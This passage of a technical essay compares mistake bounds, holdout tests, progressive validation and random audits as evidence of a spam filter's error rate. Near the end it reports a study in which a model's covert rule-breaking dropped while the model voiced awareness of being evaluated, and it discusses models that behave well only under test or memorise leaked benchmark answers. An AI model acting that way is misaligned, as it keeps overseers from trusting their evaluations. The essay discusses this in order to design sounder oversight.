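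The theorem guarantees far less than the simulation showed. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and with these settings and equal starting weights, the limit is about 10^50. That limit has no effect here, because the sum over 32,768 steps couldn't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator always asked. The simulation is encouraging evidence for that small problem, where the designers knew the correct model was in the class. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption infeasible in many real settings.

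### What the guarantee still assumes

A wrong class of rules can do more lasting damage to a filter that asks than to one that guesses. Suppose the operator assumes that exactly one of the 1,024 senders is malicious, but two are. If the first message comes from one of them, the filter asks once, eliminates every rule but one, and treats every other sender as harmless. It then delivers everything the second malicious sender writes and, because it never asks again, receives no labels that could contradict it. Li and colleagues want the limit on requests to hold even when no rule in the class is correct, so a low number of requests doesn't show that the answers the filter gives without asking are right. Random audits of those answers would expose the error.

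The person who answers must also be right. If a reviewer errs on 1% of requests, the ten-category filter has about a 10% chance of learning at least one wrong label. It then repeats the error on every later message in that category without asking again. Asking three reviewers about each category and taking the majority answer takes 30 requests and cuts the chance to about 0.3%, but only if the reviewers err independently. Plaut and colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues, compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent that learns from a reckless mentor may be just as reckless. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should deploy the system.

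Finally, the answer has to arrive before the filter acts. With a latency of 500, the filter may have to hold 5,000 messages instead of ten. The bound doesn't limit when the last request can come either, so the operator needs reviewers for the whole deployment, however rarely the filter asks. In the malicious-sender example, all 1,023 requests could come in a row, and a reviewer answering one a minute would need 17 hours. Most email can wait that long, but a self-driving car that asks its backup driver for help may have only a second or two.

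## How a mistake bound compares with a holdout test

A filter that asks about every unfamiliar message needs reviewers for as long as it runs. Many developers would rather train a predictor once, freeze it and use a holdout test to show that it is accurate enough. They set aside some labelled examples, build the predictor without them, then count how many of them it gets wrong.

### What a clean test supports

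Suppose a frozen filter classifies n test messages, all i.i.d. draws from the traffic it will later handle, and gets every one right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. Kanade, in *Mistake-Bounded Learning*, uses the inequality

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

The right-hand side falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A filter with an error rate of 3/n or more would therefore pass the test at most about one time in 20, which is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

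A test on 3,000 messages with no errors puts the error rate below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 errors in a million messages. To support the mistake bound's rate of ten in a million, the developer needs about 300,000 test messages with no errors. Reviewing them at £2 each costs £600,000. The theorem gives the same error rate without any test messages, but only if the class contains a correct rule and the true labels keep arriving.

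A test with a few errors still gives a limit. One error in 3,000 raises it from 1,000 to about 1,580 errors in a million, and ten raise it to about 5,600. For any number of errors, Hsu (2017), in *Batch learning via online prediction*, gives a simpler formula that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{true error rate} \;\le\; \text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

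For a test of 3,000 messages with no errors and δ = 5%, the formula gives a limit of 2.2%, about 22 times the figure from the 3/n rule. Hsu notes that a more careful calculation improves the formula considerably, so an assessor who sees the formula applied to a test with few errors can ask for a tighter limit.

### A category that the test misses

Suppose category 10 supplies one message in 10,000, and all of them are harmful. A test of 3,000 messages has a 74% chance of containing none of them. If the training data also contained none, the frozen filter delivers about 100 harmful messages in the next million, while a filter that keeps learning delivers one.

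The clean test's limit held, because 100 errors in a million messages is well under the 1,000 it allowed. But the limit applies to the traffic as a whole, so the filter can stay within it and still be wrong about every message of one kind. That matters if category 10 is rare because each message in it is an expensive attack on a chosen victim.

The test needs about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one from category 10. A developer who already knows about the category can collect messages from it and test them separately. Neither method helps with a kind of message that nobody has sent yet.

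### From a mistake bound to an error rate

A mistake bound doesn't normally cover a frozen predictor, but it can if the messages are i.i.d. and the developer is careful about which version to freeze. The simplest method is to run the learner for T rounds, keep the predictor it used in each round, and freeze one of them at random. Its expected error rate is at most M/T. Hsu gives the proof and credits the method to Helmbold and Warmuth:

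- Before round t, the learner has seen only earlier messages. The message in round t is therefore as new to the current predictor as any message it would meet after freezing.
- The chance of a mistake in round t therefore equals the expected error rate of that round's predictor.
- Adding these chances over all T rounds gives the expected number of mistakes, which is at most M.
- A predictor picked at random has the average of the T error rates, which is at most M/T.

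With M = 10 and 10,000 rounds, this gives 0.1%, but that is an average over all the training runs the developer might have had, and an unlucky run could produce a much worse predictor. An error rate that averages M/T can reach 20 times M/T in at most 5% of runs, so by this argument the developer needs 200,000 rounds to have 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

The reason to pick a version at random is that a mistake bound alone doesn't guarantee that the last version is any good, even though it has learned from the most examples. Suppose an engineer alters the halving algorithm to give the opposite of its usual answer in round 10,001 only. The altered learner makes at most 11 mistakes, but a developer who freezes it after 10,000 rounds gets a filter that is wrong about nearly everything.

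*Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) shows that the last version is safe to use if updates never add errors. The ten-category filter meets this condition because it keeps each category's label once it has learned it. Halving doesn't always meet it. Suppose risk scores run from 1 to 1,024, the class has one rule for each cut-off, and messages are harmful from 400 upwards. If ties count as "harmless", halving starts by calling scores above 512 harmful, so it is wrong about 113 scores. When a message with a score of 450 turns out to be harmful, halving discards every cut-off above 450 and starts calling scores above 225 harmful. It is now wrong about 174 scores, all of which it had right before.

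Developers can also let all T versions vote. When the majority is wrong about a message, at least half the versions are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice that of a randomly picked version. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes Cutkosky's newer method (2019), which changes the learner slightly so that the guarantee covers its last version instead of an average.

### Waiting for a long run without a mistake

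The "longest survivor" method, which Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant described in 1987, gives a high-confidence guarantee with fewer messages. The developer feeds random labelled messages to a learner that changes only after mistakes, and freezes the first version to get k messages right in a row. Kanade shows how to convert any learner into one that changes only after mistakes, without raising its mistake bound.

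Gretta and Price (2023), in *An Improved Online Reduction from PAC Learning to Mistake-Bounded Learning*, set the length of the run at

$$k=\frac{\ln (M/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where ε is the highest error rate the developer will accept and δ is the permitted chance of ending up with a worse one. The argument uses the same inequality as the 3/n rule:

- A version with an error rate above ε gets k messages right in a row with probability at most e^(−εk), which equals δ/M.
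- The learner has at most M + 1 versions. One that it reaches after M mistakes can't err again, so at most M versions are bad.
- The chance that any bad version passes is therefore at most M × δ/M = δ.
- No version uses more than k messages, so the whole procedure uses at most (M + 1)k.

For M = 10, an error rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, k is 5,299 and the total is at most 58,289 messages. A run of 3,000 would be too short, because up to ten bad versions would each have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed could reach 40%.

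The method usually needs far fewer messages than this limit. A version that errs on 1% of messages lasts about 100 messages on average before making a mistake, while a version good enough to last for thousands will probably pass and end the search. Gretta and Price use this observation to prove that the number of messages needed is roughly proportional to M/ε, unless δ is extremely small.

A developer could also train a filter by any method and test it once on 3,000 fresh messages. This takes much less work, but the filter may fail, and then the developer has to start again with new test messages. If the mistake bound holds, the longest survivor method always ends with a version to freeze.

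### Testing every version at the end

Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, separated learning from testing. In his method, the developer first runs the learner on a number of messages proportional to M/ε and keeps every version. The developer then tests all of them on a fresh set, whose size is proportional to ln(M/δ)/ε, and freezes the best. The total is proportional to

$$\frac{M+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

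*Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) credits Littlestone with the optimal conversion for learners whose mistake bound holds with certainty. The conversion's disadvantage is the storage needed to keep every version for testing. Eleven versions of the ten-category table take up almost no space, but 10,000 versions of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters would fill 20 terabytes. The developer can avoid storing them all by setting the test messages aside first, testing each version as it appears, and keeping only the best so far.

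A later method needs no separate test set. The developer runs the learner through the same labelled messages repeatedly until it completes a pass without a mistake. Every earlier pass contains at least one mistake, so there are at most M + 1 passes. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, prove that for the Perceptron, a learner that adjusts the weights of a linear rule after each mistake, this method works as well as Littlestone's up to constant factors.

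The Perceptron has a finite mistake bound only under an extra assumption about the inputs. If every input lies within distance D of the origin, and a plane through the origin separates harmful from harmless inputs with a gap of at least γ on each side, the Perceptron makes at most D²/γ² mistakes. With D = 1, the bound is 100 for a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.01. With no gap, there is no bound. If a supplier's bound for a linear filter relies on such a gap, the supplier should state its size.

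### Predictors with a good error rate and no mistake bound

A finite mistake bound leads to a low error rate under i.i.d. inputs, but a learner can have a low error rate without such a bound. For example, no learner has a finite mistake bound for cut-offs on a continuous risk score. If the messages are i.i.d., however, the developer can easily learn a cut-off by collecting n labelled messages and choosing the lowest score among the harmful ones.

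This rule errs only on harmful messages that score below the chosen cut-off. If such messages made up more than a fraction ε of the traffic, the sample must have missed all of them, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^n. So about 3,000 messages give 95% confidence in an error rate below 0.1%, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. The adversary's bisection isn't a threat here because random messages rarely score so close to the true cut-off.

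The gap can be large for finite classes too. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) studies people who alter their inputs to obtain a favourable label, by amounts the learner doesn't know in advance. If the learner must choose a rule before seeing a person's original features, then for some class of N rules, no learner has a mistake bound below N − 1. If people are drawn at random and the learner sees their original features afterwards, the number of examples needed for an accurate frozen predictor grows only with the square of log N.

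A mistake bound may be missing or very large only because the worst possible sequence is much harder than the inputs the predictor ordinarily receives, so an assessor shouldn't treat this as evidence that the predictor is bad.

### Using the running record as a test

An updating filter classifies each message before training on it, so every message also serves as a test. *Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) introduced progressive validation, which divides the number of mistakes by the number of messages to estimate the error rate of a filter picked at random from the versions that made the predictions.

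This is a fair test even though each version depends on the earlier messages, because the learner fixes each version before the next message arrives. The version's chance of a mistake on that message therefore equals its error rate, whatever happened before. Over a long run, the lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel. The argument holds even if the class contains no correct rule and M is infinite.

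Blum and colleagues prove that the usual confidence formula applies to progressive validation as it does to a separate holdout set of the same size. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled messages. Training on 7,000 and testing on 3,000 gives a margin of 2.2 percentage points by Hsu's formula. Progressive validation uses all 10,000 for both training and testing, which gives a margin of 1.2 points.

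An experiment comparing an ordinary holdout test with progressive validation shows why the extra training can matter. A learner had to find which of 1,000 yes-or-no features determined the label. Each example ruled out about half the remaining features, so the predictions should be little better than coin tosses until about the tenth example and then improve quickly. The experiment used ten test examples for each method and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. The holdout method produced much worse predictors because its learner never trained on the ten test examples.

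The same paper examines k-fold cross-validation, in which the developer splits the data into k groups, trains k predictors that each leave out a different group, and tests each predictor on the group it left out. The average result is at least as accurate an estimate as a test on a single group. But the margin that Blum and colleagues prove for the average is no smaller than for a single group. With 3,000 messages in ten groups, that is the margin of a 300-message test, about seven points.

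They also give an extreme case in which half the traffic is harmful and a useless learner predicts "harmful" whenever it has seen an even number of harmful messages. Its true error rate is 50%, but leaving out one message at a time gives an estimate of 0% if the data contain an odd number of harmful messages and 100% if they contain an even number.

Progressive validation estimates the error rate of a randomly chosen earlier version, which may be worse than the current one. It also needs the true label for every prediction in the record. A spam filter that gets labels only for the messages it delivers can't count the harmless ones it blocks as mistakes, so its recorded error rate will be too low.

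### How holdout tests fail

All these calculations assume that the test resembles the deployment. If fraudsters discover that the frozen filter delivers category 10 and raise its share of the traffic from one message in 10,000 to one in ten, errors per million messages rise from 100 to 100,000. The developer's clean test on 3,000 messages fairly sampled the traffic before this change, so it doesn't measure the new error rate.

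Testing many versions of a predictor also makes a perfect score weaker evidence. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the filter, each with a true error rate of 0.1%, and each version has an independent 5% chance of making no errors on 3,000 messages. The chance that at least one makes no errors is 64%. If the developer reports only that version, the assessor sees a perfect score and doesn't know about the other 19.

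A larger test fixes this if the assessor knows how many attempts there were. For 20 attempts and 95% confidence overall, the test needs ln(20/0.05)/0.001, or about 6,000 messages. The developer may design each version after the previous one fails, provided the tester reveals only "pass" or "fail" and the developer stops at the first pass. But if the developer can see which messages the filter got wrong, no such correction works, because a filter that stores the 3,000 correct answers will pass every time and may be wrong about every other message.

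Public benchmarks for AI models have this problem because their questions can end up in the training data. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, updated its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems.

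Leaked answers raise a score and labelling errors usually lower it, so the score alone doesn't show how much of either is present. A perfect score can be a sign of leaked answers. If reviewers mislabelled 1% of 3,000 test messages at random, a perfect filter would appear to make about 30 errors. A filter that matched all 3,000 labels would have reproduced the reviewers' mistakes, most likely because it had seen the answers.

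Systematic labelling errors are harder to spot, because a filter that has learned its reviewers' errors will pass a test labelled by the same reviewers.

A holdout test can also fail when a model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on a training method meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

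More test questions of the same kind won't solve this, because 300,000 questions that a predictor can recognise as a test only measure how it behaves when it can tell it's being tested. The ten-category filter can't behave differently under test, since its prediction depends only on the message's category and the labels it has received. Someone can verify this by reading the filter's code, but nobody can yet do the same for a large language model.

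### Christiano's case for online guarantees

Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* compares online guarantees (regret bounds) with batch guarantees. Under a batch guarantee, the predictor should do almost as well on average as the best fixed predictor in some comparison class, but only on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Mohri's *Online Learning Basics* draws the same contrast between analysis that assumes a fixed distribution and worst-case analysis that assumes none.

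Christiano considers the batch guarantee "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", because data collected after training normally come from a different distribution. He thinks an online guarantee is almost as easy to get and often gives strong bounds for real systems.

His objection to batch guarantees is sound, as the fraudsters who exploit category 10 illustrate. His claim about ease is less convincing, because cut-offs on a continuous risk score have an excellent batch guarantee but no useful online one. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, warn that low regret against the best rule in a class is hard to achieve, both statistically and computationally, and is possible only if the class is not too complex.

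A near-optimal regret guarantee can require an extreme amount of computation. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, study logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability from a weighted sum of features. An earlier algorithm with such a guarantee needed computation proportional to n^37 for n predictions, ignoring other factors. Their improved version needs n^5, which is still 10^30 for a million messages. Simple gradient methods need only n steps, but their regret grows with √n instead of log n.

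A holdout test also differs from the batch guarantee that Christiano rejects, which compares a predictor with the best rule in a class. The test measures the predictor itself, so it doesn't matter how large the class is or whether it contains a correct rule. Blum and colleagues note that the confidence bounds for a holdout test hold "regardless of the learning algorithm". For a network with a billion parameters, counting the possible rules gave a useless bound of 16 billion mistakes. If that network gets all 3,000 fresh messages in a test right, the assessor can put its error rate below 0.1% on traffic of that kind.

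Under i.i.d. inputs, a developer can convert a regret bound into an error rate as with a mistake bound, by dividing by the number of rounds. For 1,024 rules and a million messages, the regret bound of about 1,860 gives a predictor whose expected error rate is at most 0.19 percentage points above that of the best rule. If the best rule is wrong 3% of the time, the limit is 3.19%. Lugosi and Neu point out that a relative bound like this doesn't give a confidence limit on the error rate itself.

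Random sampling can also remove the need for the i.i.d. assumption for messages that have already arrived. Suppose an adversary chose all of the million messages the filter has classified, and an auditor picks 3,000 of them at random and finds no errors. If the filter had made 1,000 or more errors, the chance of finding none would have been less than 5%. This holds for any million messages, because the randomness comes from the auditor's choice. The filter's predictions have to be final before anyone knows which messages the auditor will check, so that recognising an audit afterwards can't help a system that behaves well only under test.

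Such an audit covers only the million messages it sampled from, not the next million. An operator who can hold messages for a day can audit each batch before delivering it. That would answer much of Christiano's objection for ordinary email. It wouldn't work for a predictor that has to act immediately, or where fewer than 1,000 errors in a million could still be a disaster.

### What each kind of evidence covers

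| | Mistake bound | Clean holdout test | Progressive validation | Random audit of past messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A learner that keeps updating | One frozen predictor | A random choice among the versions used | The predictions already made |
| Assumption about inputs | None, except that their labels fit a rule in the class | i.i.d., from the traffic to come | i.i.d., from the traffic to come | None |
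| Needs a correct rule in the class | Yes | No | No | No |
| True labels needed | After every prediction, or at least after every mistake | For the test messages | For every prediction | For the sampled messages |
| Result for the filter | At most 10 errors in a million | After 3,000 clean tests, a rate below 1,000 in a million | After ten mistakes in a million, a rate below about 1,230 in a million | After 3,000 clean checks, fewer than 1,000 errors in that million |
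| Confidence | Certain | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| What it misses | Inputs that no rule fits; when mistakes occur and what they cost | Changed traffic, rare categories, leaked answers | Changed traffic; how the current version differs from earlier ones | Future messages, rare errors |

The figure for progressive validation comes from Hsu's formula, which is loose when there are so few mistakes. Blum and colleagues credit Littlestone with proving a version that is much tighter when mistakes are rare.

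An operator can combine a holdout test with a mistake bound by testing the filter before launch and leaving its updates on afterwards. The test limits the filter's error rate at launch if the traffic stays the same. If the traffic changes, the mistake bound still limits the total number of mistakes to ten, as long as the categories keep their labels. If category 4 turns out to mix real and fake invoices, the mistake bound no longer applies, but the test result still holds for traffic that resembles the test messages, including in the share that comes from category 4.

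Updating a predictor can make its test result out of date. This isn't a problem for the ten-category filter, because a correct label never causes it to forget another category. With a neural network, an update that corrects one prediction may change many others, and the earlier test covered only the old version. The operator can keep the tested version in service while a copy learns from new labels, then switch to the copy once it passes its own test. For 95% confidence that none of 20 successive replacements has an error rate of 0.1% or more, each must classify about 6,000 fresh messages without a mistake. After each test, the operator can use its messages to train the next version.

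If the budget allows only 3,000 careful reviews, the operator should give the test messages to the fraud investigators and leave the routine labels to the ordinary reviewers. Otherwise the test can't reveal errors the filter learned from those reviewers.
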